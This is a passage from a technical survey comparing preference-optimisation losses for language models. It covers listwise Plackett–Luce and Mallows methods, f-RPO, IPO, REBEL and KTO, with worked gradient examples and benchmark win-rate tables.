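Most losses, including ordinary DPO, improved when lists grew beyond two responses, so part of the benefit of ranked data doesn't require a listwise loss. Only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as the lists grew longer. Replacing either its label term or its position term with a constant made it worse.

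The weakest results came from losses that fit each response's label separately. On TL;DR, with the reward model as judge, regression on the labels had a win rate of 49.4%, and a sigmoid cross-entropy loss on each label had 64.1%. The softmax loss, which uses the whole list, reached 75.4% but still trailed the pairwise losses. Regression does set a prompt's constant, but to a poor value. The labels average 0.5 for every prompt, and at the $\beta$ of 0.05 used in these tests, an implicit reward of 0.5 means a response is $e^{10}$ times as likely as under the reference model. Typical samples from a model can't all become that much more likely.

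*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) built ranked lists of segments of an agent's behaviour and trained a reward model on them. The results also favoured pairs, with the pairwise loss on pairs from those lists outperforming the Plackett–Luce loss in most cases.

### Choosing the best few

*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) describes ranked choice preference optimization, in which a rater or reward model picks the best response in a list, or ranks the best few, instead of ranking them all. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the likelihood then includes only the factors for those choices.

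They also test a Mallows model, in which the probability of a choice depends on a response's rank rather than its score. With a dispersion parameter of 0.5, the best of three responses wins 57% of the time, the next 29% and the worst 14%, however much they differ in quality. The exact loss counts ranking mistakes, so it changes in steps, and Tang and Feng replace each step with a sigmoid. A pair with margin $m$ then has a gradient weight proportional to $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$. If the model misranks a pair by a margin of 4, this factor is 0.02, while the Bradley–Terry prediction error is 0.98. Labels that strongly contradict the model therefore have little effect on training, which limits the harm from wrong labels but also slows the correction of serious errors.

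Tang and Feng trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with a reward model ranking five responses to each. GPT-4.1-mini judged the results:

| Training loss | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% |
| DPO on all pairs from a top-two ranking | 33.0% | 38.5% | 29.6% |
| Plackett–Luce, best of five | 41.3% | 48.1% | 35.6% |
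| Plackett–Luce, top two of five | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% |
| Mallows, pairs | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% |
| Mallows, top two of five | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% |

The best list method gained almost 13 points over DPO in raw win rate but less than one point after correcting for length, so longer answers probably account for much of the raw gain. The Mallows loss achieved two thirds of that raw gain on ordinary pairs, so the choice of ranking model mattered more than using lists. With Plackett–Luce, naming a second-best response did not help on AlpacaEval.

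All-pairs DPO did much worse here than DPO on single pairs, whereas Liu and colleagues found that extra pairs helped. Differences in models, data and tuning could contribute, and neither result is enough to tell whether extra pairs help in general. The Mallows top-two method was not always ahead on other base models. With Gemma-2-9B, its length-corrected win rate was 55.6%, compared with 58.0% for DPO.

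### Ranked divergences

Haldar and colleagues do not model the probability of a ranking at all. Their method, f-RPO, trains the policy to separate two distributions of responses, one that favours the higher places in a ranking and one that favours the lower places. The loss estimates an f-divergence between the two. For one prompt, the reverse-KL version is

$$\sum_i\bigl(B_i\,e^{-s_i}+A_i\,s_i\bigr),$$

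where $B_i$ is the weight of place $i$ as a preferred response and $A_i$ its weight as a rejected one. For three responses, their default choices give $B=(0.67,\,0.33,\,0)$ and $A=(0,\,0.22,\,0.78)$.

When all implicit rewards are zero, f-RPO's updates are +0.67, +0.11 and −0.78, very close to Plackett–Luce's. If all three rewards drop to −2, the Plackett–Luce updates stay the same, while f-RPO's become +4.93, +2.24 and −0.78. These large upward updates should counteract likelihood displacement. Another version of f-RPO, based on total variation, lacks this effect because its updates shrink as the rewards move away from zero.

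f-RPO does fix a zero point for each prompt, but not an absolute standard of quality. In the paper's theory, the ideal implicit reward depends only on how a response ranks among possible responses to the same prompt. An average answer therefore has the same ideal reward whether the typical answers to that prompt are excellent or terrible. A theorem shows that the ideal rewards preserve the true order, given suitable place weights and unlimited data. The policy's probabilities preserve it as well if $\beta$ is small enough to overcome the reference model's own preferences.

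Haldar and colleagues compared the losses by how well each policy's length-normalised log-probabilities reproduced the reward model's ranking of five responses. With Qwen2.5-0.5B and an equal number of training steps, the rank correlation rose from 0.031 before training to 0.100 for pairwise DPO, 0.113 for Plackett–Luce DPO and 0.165 for reverse-KL f-RPO. The standard errors over five seeds were at most 0.004. However, the list losses may have used more data than pairwise DPO in the same number of steps, because a list of five responses contains ten pairwise comparisons.

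Across four models, the total-variation version won 55% to 95% of AlpacaEval comparisons against its own base model, while Plackett–Luce DPO won 49% to 69%. These win rates are not corrected for response length.

Haldar and colleagues found that longer rankings improved the results, whereas Tang and Feng found that ranking two of five responses was usually enough. This may be because Haldar and colleagues kept only lists in which neighbouring responses had clearly different scores, so their longer rankings contained few near-ties.

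### Uncertain rankings

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, assume that a ranking may be wrong and train against the worst plausible alternative. If $\rho$ is the share of doubt, their loss is

$$(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PL}}(\text{observed ranking})+\rho\,\max_{\text{rankings}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PL}}.$$

Wu and colleagues prove that the worst ranking always lists the responses from the lowest score to the highest, so there is no need to search all possible rankings, of which there are 40,320 for eight responses. For scores of 2, 1 and 0 in the observed order, the ordinary loss is 0.72 and the worst-case loss is 3.72. With $\rho=0.1$, the robust loss is 1.02.

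With two responses, if the model agrees with the label, the loss is the same as with label smoothing, so for $\rho=0.1$ the gradient reverses once the margin exceeds 2.2. If the model disagrees with the label, the observed ranking is already the worst one, and the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss. The method therefore restrains overconfidence but, unlike the Mallows loss, does not reduce the weight of labels that contradict the model, many of which may be wrong.

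The robust loss is convex for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in their parameters, up to normalisation, and Wu and colleagues prove that training such policies on a fixed dataset approaches the minimum loss. That guarantee does not extend to fine-tuning a whole network. In their experiments, the correction largely preserved performance when labels were clean and helped most when errors affected the top of the ranking. It also made longer lists more reliable when a reward model ranked fresh responses from the policy.

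### The cross-entropy method

A ranking can also be used to select training examples. The cross-entropy method, an optimisation technique from the 1990s, samples candidates, keeps the best and fits the sampling distribution to them. De Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026) adapt it to language-model agents in *Follow the Winners*. Their method stores past attempts, repeatedly draws small random groups of $C$, and trains the policy to imitate the best $K$ of each group. They also derive DPO within the same framework, as the Plackett–Luce case with two items.

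The method reduces variance by discarding reward size, so one extreme reward cannot dominate an update. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't need several attempts at the same task from the same starting state. On Search-R1, a question-answering benchmark with a search tool, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 35.5% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points over three seeds. The published results were 33.6% for GRPO and 32.5% for PPO. On the puzzle game Sokoban, the method learned about as well as GRPO and PPO, and its results varied less between seeds than those of REINFORCE++, which uses neither groups nor a value model. Variation between seeds reflects a whole training run, so it is only indirect evidence about gradient variance.

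Ties caused the method's clearest failure. Keeping three of every five attempts on Sokoban made training collapse after the success rate peaked at about 40%. Sokoban rewards are essentially success or failure, and at a 40% success rate, 68% of random groups of five contain fewer than three successes. The filter then fills the remaining places with failures, which the policy learns to imitate. If the filter keeps only one attempt, it keeps a failure in 8% of groups.

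Ranking also discards the size of the differences between rewards, which matters when rewards are random. Suppose one action always earns 10, and another earns normally distributed rewards with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. The worse action then wins 46% of individual comparisons. In such a test, both DPO and the filter drifted towards choosing at random as the noise increased, while GRPO kept finding the better action if the learning rate was low enough. When rewards were occasionally enormous, GRPO failed and the rank-based methods remained stable.

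### Labelling cost, ties and mistakes

Liu and colleagues note that a ranked list spreads the time spent reading the prompt over several responses. Ranking five responses may therefore well be faster than labelling ten separate pairs. But when the responses are nearly tied, the ranking is only about as informative as five independent comparisons, so it saves labour only if it takes less than half as long as labelling the ten pairs.

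People often disagree even when they only have to pick the best response from a short list. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its authors agreed with each other on the best of four responses about 60% of the time, and with hired labellers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Random choice would give 25%. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao cite advice to rank no more than seven options.

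An AI judge removes most of the human labour, but it still makes errors. Comparing every pair in a list of eight takes 28 judgements. Merge sort needs at most 17, but one wrong judgement can then put several responses in the wrong place. *HAF-RM* (2024) warns that errors accumulate over repeated comparisons and that ranking eight responses at once may be imprecise. As a compromise, it has GPT rank two groups of four and then rank the top two from each group together. This finds the best two responses in three calls, while ranking all eight takes five.

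Longer lists can also help in test sets. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) simulated a fixed budget of pairwise comparisons and measured how well a reward model's test accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy. Using more responses per prompt improved the prediction for best-of-N selection, though returns diminished quickly when the budget was small, but made no significant difference for PPO.

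Plackett–Luce cannot represent ties. A rater who must order two equally good responses chooses at random, and the loss treats that choice as a real preference. If the ties are at the bottom of the list, the developer can drop the factors for those places. For three responses with equal scores, keeping only the rater's first choice raises that response's score by 0.67 and lowers each of the others by 0.33. If the ties are elsewhere, an all-pairs loss can leave out the tied pairs.

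Tang and Feng's results support ranking only the top few responses instead of the whole list. With the Mallows loss and lists of five, the raw AlpacaEval win rate was 51.2% when only the top response was ranked, 53.0% for the top two, 52.6% for the top three and 51.1% for the top four, which determines the full order. Arena-Hard scores were slightly higher for the top three, but the difference was smaller than the margin of error. Training took 3.5 hours with five responses per prompt and 2.3 hours with two, and the number of ranked places had almost no effect on the time. Ranking only the top two therefore saves labelling effort, and using a shorter list also saves computation.

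## Replacing the Bradley–Terry likelihood

The Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce losses fit the probabilities of people's choices. Instead, identity preference optimization (IPO) fits a fixed gap between two log-ratios, REBEL fits the difference between two reward scores, and Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) fits a separate good or bad label for each response.

### Near-certain preferences

If every rater prefers response A to response B, the Bradley–Terry probability has to be 1, which no finite margin can produce. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, work out what this does to the policy. They start from a family of objectives,

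$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\bigl[\Psi\bigl(\Pr(y\succ y')\bigr)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution that supplies the responses for comparison and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both correspond to $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, the log-odds.

The log-odds of a preference have no upper limit. Raising a preference from 50% to 60% adds about 0.4 to them, and so does raising one from 99% to 99.3%. At 100% the log-odds are infinite, so the ideal policy gives response B zero probability however large $\beta$ is. The KL penalty therefore has less and less influence as preferences approach certainty.

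Small datasets can produce this certainty by chance. If 80% of people prefer A and three of them label the pair, all three choose A 51% of the time. A pair with only one label is always unanimous. In a real network, shared parameters and early stopping keep the margins finite. Azar and colleagues argue that a separate reward model adds protection because developers regularise it and it underfits extreme preferences, and that DPO lacks this protection.

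### IPO's finite target

IPO sets $\Psi(q)=q$, so the objective contains the preference probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. Write $h$ for the gap between the two log-ratios:

$$h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

(The DPO margin is $\beta h$.) Azar and colleagues show that a regression can solve the new objective. Each labelled pair enters it twice, once in each order, with a target of $1/\beta$ when the chosen response comes first and 0 when it comes second. The average of $(h-1/\beta)^2$ and $h^2$ is lowest halfway between the targets, which gives the loss

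$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\beta\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

At $\beta=0.1$, training widens the gap until it reaches 5 and narrows it if it goes further. When raters disagree about a pair, the best gap is smaller. If a fraction $p$ of them prefer A, the average IPO loss is lowest at $h=(2p-1)/(2\beta)$, while DPO's is lowest at the log-odds of $p$ divided by $\beta$:

| Share preferring A | Best gap under DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | Best gap under IPO, $\beta=0.1$ |
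|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No limit | 5.0 |

When the preference probability is near 50%, IPO behaves like DPO with a $\beta$ four times as large. Comparing the two at the same $\beta$ therefore mostly shows the effect of different regularisation strengths.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the ideal IPO policy in closed form. The policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{w/\beta}$ and renormalises, where $w$ is the response's average win rate against responses from $\mu$. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the odds between two responses can change by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. But a response's win rate depends on which responses it is compared with, so adding many weak responses to a dataset can change IPO's ideal policy even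 if nobody's preferences change. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) builds on this dependence.

A fixed target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a pair with zero IPO loss remains misranked if the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the chosen one by more than the target. If the difference is 8, meeting a target of 5 still leaves the rejected response about 20 times as likely as the chosen one.

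Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with three or four possible responses. In the clearest one, the dataset ranked three responses by comparing each pair once. DPO converged to always giving the top response at every $\beta$ they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy when $\beta$ was larger.

Two of their other examples are less convincing. One is meant to show DPO giving zero probability to a response that never wins, but the printed dataset contains no comparisons with that response, so DPO's loss would give it no gradient. In the other, DPO reportedly prefers a response that beats one rival 99% of the time and usually loses to the other two, over a response that beats all three rivals 75% of the time. This cannot be DPO's optimum if all pairs are equally common, because fitted Bradley–Terry scores then follow the order of expected wins, which are 1.49 for the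 first response and 2.25 for the second.

IPO doesn't make individual labels less noisy either. The update to $h$ from one label is proportional to $1-2\beta h$ if the rater picks A and $-1-2\beta h$ if not, so its variance is $4p(1-p)$ throughout training. At the start, the ratio of the average update to its standard deviation is the same as for the Bradley–Terry loss.

### REBEL's regression on rewards

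Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, use the reward model's scores directly instead of turning them into a preference label. Their method works in rounds. Each round starts from the current policy $\pi_t$, samples two responses $y$ and $y'$ to each prompt, and minimises

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right]-\bigl[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\bigr]\right)^2.$$

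The derivation follows DPO's, with $\eta$ in place of $1/\beta$, but the KL penalty is relative to the previous round's policy.

Take a reward difference of 0.5, with $\eta$ and DPO's $\beta$ both set to 1. The table gives the coefficient with which each loss widens the margin when the higher-scoring response is labelled as chosen:

| Current margin | REBEL | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
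| 0.5 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 1 | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| 2 | −3.0 | 0.12 |

REBEL's gradient vanishes at a margin of 0.5 and reverses beyond it, while the Bradley–Terry loss on a single label keeps widening the margin; its gradient coefficient at 0.5 is 0.38. If people chose according to a reward difference of 0.5, 38% of them would pick the other response, and the average Bradley–Terry gradient at this margin would also be zero. The two losses then have the same target, but REBEL gets it directly from the reward difference, without the noise of individual labels.

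REBEL relies on the reward model to do the averaging, so it depends on that model's accuracy. If the true difference is 0.5 and the model's is 0.9, every update on that pair targets 0.9. REBEL needs a score for both responses and differences whose size is meaningful, whereas DPO needs only a label for which response is better. Adding an arbitrary constant to all of a prompt's scores does no harm, because it cancels in the difference. A smaller $\eta$ can offset a uniformly inflated scale, but not a scale that varies between prompts. Since reward models commonly come from Bradley–Terry training, REBEL often moves that likelihood to an earlier stage without removing it.

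At the start of each round, the log-ratios are zero and REBEL's gradient is proportional to the reward difference times the difference of the two log-probability gradients. This is the RLOO gradient for two samples. Gao and colleagues also show that solving a linearised version of the regression gives the natural policy gradient, a classical method that measures step size by how much the policy's distribution changes.

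### REBEL's results and guarantee

On TL;DR summaries, GPT-4 compared each policy's output with the human reference. Gao and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes, with these win rates:

| Method | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 24.9% | 28.2% | 45.2% |
| Offline DPO | 42.7% | 53.7% | 68.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 63.1% | – |
| PPO | 51.7% | 67.4% | 77.6% |
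| RLOO, four samples | – | – | 77.9% |
| REBEL | 55.1% | 70.2% | 78.1% |

Iterative DPO is the most informative baseline because it differs from REBEL only in replacing the squared loss with the DPO loss, labelling the higher-scoring response as chosen. REBEL beats it by 7 to 8 points, which suggests that the size of the reward difference is useful. REBEL leads PPO by about 3 points in the smaller models, at a slightly higher KL divergence. At 6.9B, the PPO and RLOO figures come from other papers, and the differences are too small to matter. REBEL needs less compute than either because it uses no value model and only two samples per prompt.

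A second experiment trained DPO and REBEL on the same data, the best and worst of five responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After one round, REBEL's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 48.3% and DPO's was 44.9%, but their raw win rates (41.8% and 41.6%) and Arena-Hard scores (34.5% and 34.0%) were nearly equal. Two more rounds of REBEL raised its AlpacaEval figure slightly but lowered its Arena-Hard score to 30.0%, a drop that Gao and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

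Their main theorem says that at least one of the policies from $T$ rounds comes close to any comparison policy $\pi^*$ in expected reward. The shortfall is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac1T}+\sqrt{C\,\epsilon},\qquad C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)},$$

where $\epsilon$ bounds each round's average squared regression error on new samples and $\mu$ is the distribution of the second response. The theorem requires only a small average error, which is much weaker than accuracy on every possible response. But $C$ can be enormous for text. If $\pi^*$ makes each token of one 100-token response just 10% more likely than $\mu$ does, $C$ is already about 14,000. The guarantee also concerns the reward model's score, so it says nothing about errors in that score.

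### KTO's separate labels

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train on single responses, each labelled desirable or undesirable. The method takes its name from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Let $\ell$ be a response's log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. The loss is

$$\lambda_D\bigl[1-\sigma\bigl(\beta(\ell-z_0)\bigr)\bigr]\;\text{for a good response},\qquad\lambda_U\bigl[1-\sigma\bigl(\beta(z_0-\ell)\bigr)\bigr]\;\text{for a bad one.}$$

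The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Sampling from the policy to estimate it would be slow, so the code pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased.

Training treats the reference point $z_0$ as a constant, so it never changes the direction of an update. Updates always push good responses up and bad ones down, with a weight proportional to $s(1-s)$, where $s=\sigma(\beta(\ell-z_0))$. The weight peaks at 0.25 when $\ell=z_0$, so the reference point determines which examples have the most influence. At $\beta=0.1$ and $z_0=0$, the weight falls to 0.10 for a log-ratio of −20 and to 0.007 for −50. A good response keeps a large weight until its log-ratio is well above the reference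 point.

Small weights at both extremes limit the damage from wrong labels, but they also slow the correction of serious mistakes. DPO instead gives its largest weights to the pairs the model misranks most. Removing $z_0$ lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 53.5% to 49.5% and its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 52.6% to 49.0%.

Margins can still grow without limit under KTO. If 60% of the labels for a response are good and 40% are bad, with equal $\lambda$ values and a fixed $z_0$, the average loss is a constant minus $0.2\,\sigma(\beta(\ell-z_0))$. This loss keeps falling as $\ell$ grows, so even a modest majority pushes $\ell$ up indefinitely, though more slowly as the gradient shrinks. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the optimal margin is finite for a 60/40 split and unbounded only when the labels are unanimous.

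Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO handles contradictory labels better than DPO. They prove that DPO's optimal policy may favour the response that a minority prefers, while a KTO update always raises the majority's response relative to the other. But this compares an optimum with a single update, and a DPO step from the reference model also favours the majority's response on average. With a 60% majority and $\beta=0.1$, DPO's optimum favours the minority's response only if the reference model already favoured it by a factor of more than 58. In that case, the KL penalty is keeping the policy close to the reference model, as intended.

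KTO has the practical advantage of not needing pairs. On the OpenAssistant dataset, KTO trained on one response per prompt had a win rate of 63.1% against the dataset's target responses, compared with 60.0% for DPO, with 72% less data. The 90% intervals, about ±3.6 points, overlap. When the numbers of good and bad examples differ, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making the total weight on good examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight on bad ones. With ten bad examples for every good one and $\lambda_U=1$, $\lambda_D$ should be between 10 and 15.

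On UltraFeedback, KTO scored 53.5% on GSM8K, compared with 40.0% for DPO, but these runs generally used DPO's default learning rate for every method. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO's best learning rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's, so the two methods were not equally well tuned. They recommend KTO for naturally binary or noisy feedback and expect DPO to work better on preference pairs with little noise and few contradictions.

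### Finite targets and the direction of the update

With $a$ and $b$ again for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, the losses differ only in the coefficients on these vectors:

| Loss | Movement of the parameters is proportional to |
|---|---|
| DPO | $\bigl(1-\sigma(\beta h)\bigr)(a-b)$ |
| IPO | $(1-2\beta h)(a-b)$ |
| REBEL | $(\Delta r-h/\eta)(a-b)$ |
| KTO, one good and one bad response | $\lambda_D s_w(1-s_w)\,a-\lambda_U s_l(1-s_l)\,b$ |

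(For REBEL, $\Delta r$ is the reward difference and $h$ is measured from the round's starting policy.)

IPO and REBEL scale the same difference $a-b$ as DPO, so if gradient entanglement makes a DPO step lower the chosen response's probability, a step towards a finite target lowers it too. The finite target only limits how far a pair can lower the probability of its own chosen response. For the earlier pair with $\|a\|^2=4$, $\|b\|^2=9$ and $\langle a,b\rangle=5$, the chosen log-probability falls by 1 for every 3 that the gap grows. If those values stayed constant, it would have fallen by about 1.7 when IPO reached its target of 5, and by about 17 if DPO reached a gap of 50.

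Neither DPO nor IPO limits how far the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses can fall together. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that both losses control the ratio of the two probabilities but not how far each moves from the reference model. Log-ratios to the reference model of 2 and −3 give the same IPO loss as −60 and −65, because both pairs differ by 5. In an appendix, Azar and colleagues give an example in which one of three responses never appears in the data, and infinitely many policies minimise the IPO loss.

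KTO's two coefficients can differ. With $\lambda_D=1.5$ and $\lambda_U=1$, the first step on the example pair raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one, because the ratio of 1.5 is within that pair's safe range of 1.25 to 1.8. With equal $\lambda$ values, the first step has the same direction as DPO's, but the ratio changes during training. If the chosen and rejected log-ratios have fallen to −30 and −50, KTO at $\beta=0.1$ and $z_0=0$ gives the chosen response 6.8 times the weight of the rejected one. That counteracts displacement, but for this pair it would also raise the rejected response.

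If the policy starts from the reference model, DPO, IPO and KTO (with equal $\lambda$ values) therefore start in the same average direction on the same balanced pairs. Any difference between the trained models has to come from later steps or the size of the steps.

### Offline comparisons

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared eight direct losses using the same fine-tuned starting models, the same pairs and the same kind of search, with at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. On TL;DR summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, DPO had a win rate of 91.2% and IPO 91.4%. On Arena-Hard with Llama 3.1 8B, DPO scored 19.0%, IPO 19.1%, SimPO 21.5% and ORPO, which compares odds instead of probability ratios, 20.9%. Each score has an uncertainty of nearly 2 points. IPO had the best length-corrected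 AlpacaEval result with Mistral 7B, but its advantage is not consistent.

Tuning mattered more than these differences. Adding a tuned $\beta$ to one of the weaker losses, ASFT, raised its length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate by 8.3 points. *ConfPO* (2025) similarly concludes from the wider literature that variants such as IPO and KTO show no consistent advantage over standard DPO, with SimPO as an exception.

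Four of the eight losses push the two responses up or down separately, and they did worse than the other four with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Llama models trained with them scored 13.5% to 17.3% on Arena-Hard. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that such losses use some of the network's capacity to shift all of a prompt's scores, even for pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Pairwise losses don't change when both responses' scores shift equally, which permits displacement but may also leave more capacity for ranking. KTO also treats responses separately, but neither it nor REBEL was among the eight.

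Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, do include KTO, along with PPO and GRPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and then tested it on news articles. The initial fine-tuning used either Reddit data alone or a mixture of Reddit and news:

| Method | News win rate, Reddit fine-tuning | News win rate, mixed fine-tuning |
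|---|---|---|
| DPO | 38.3% | 68.5% |
| KTO | 51.1% | 55.4% |
| ORPO | 35.3% | 57.0% |
| GRPO | 58.8% | 60.7% |

After fine-tuning on Reddit data, DPO won more than 85% of comparisons on Reddit posts and GRPO won 62.6%, but GRPO transferred much better to news. With mixed fine-tuning, DPO was best on news, and PPO reached 58.1%. Changing the fine-tuning data changed DPO's win rate by 30 points. Fine-tuning on a larger model's news summaries, without preference training, reached 83.4%. The win rates are not corrected for length.

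### Online comparisons

The source of the responses matters at least as much as the loss. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on responses generated once at the start, every few steps, or at every step. They compared these runs with a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by its standard deviation. GPT-4o judged the responses on the two chat benchmarks.

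| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 21.3% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 38.3% | 38.2% |
| DPO, policy refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 60.1% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 55.0% | 54.3% |

Online DPO scored 22 points higher than offline DPO on AlpacaEval with the same Bradley–Terry loss. Neither online DPO nor GRPO was clearly better. GRPO led on Arena-Hard in these results, but online DPO led 62.8% to 59.1% when an older GPT-4 model was the judge.

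In the mathematics runs, the probabilities of the chosen responses did not fall substantially, and adding a fine-tuning term to protect them did not help. Displacement may therefore be less of a problem when the policy writes its own training responses. However, DPO runs often diverged suddenly. Increasing epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser's denominator, made this rarer. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that with a tiny epsilon, Adam takes steps of nearly constant size even when the gradient is close to zero, so the updates are mostly noise. A loss with a finite target could have the same problem, since its gradients also approach zero near the target.

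Policy-gradient methods can still beat DPO. In Gao and colleagues' TL;DR experiments, PPO outperformed even iterative DPO by more than 4 points at both model sizes where they ran the two methods. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes carefully tuned PPO with fresh samples as competitive with or stronger than DPO on difficult alignment tasks.

Good offline results do not guarantee that an objective will work online. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, show that SimPO's loss, apart from its length correction and target margin, follows from an objective that rewards varied output instead of penalising distance from a reference model. They then optimised a length-normalised version of that objective online with RLOO on TL;DR. With Pythia 2.8B, the trained model exploited the reward model's errors in every setting and failed to beat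 the fine-tuned model it started from. Ordinary KL-penalised training stayed stable at learning rates 10 to 20 times as high. Most of these runs used a single random seed.
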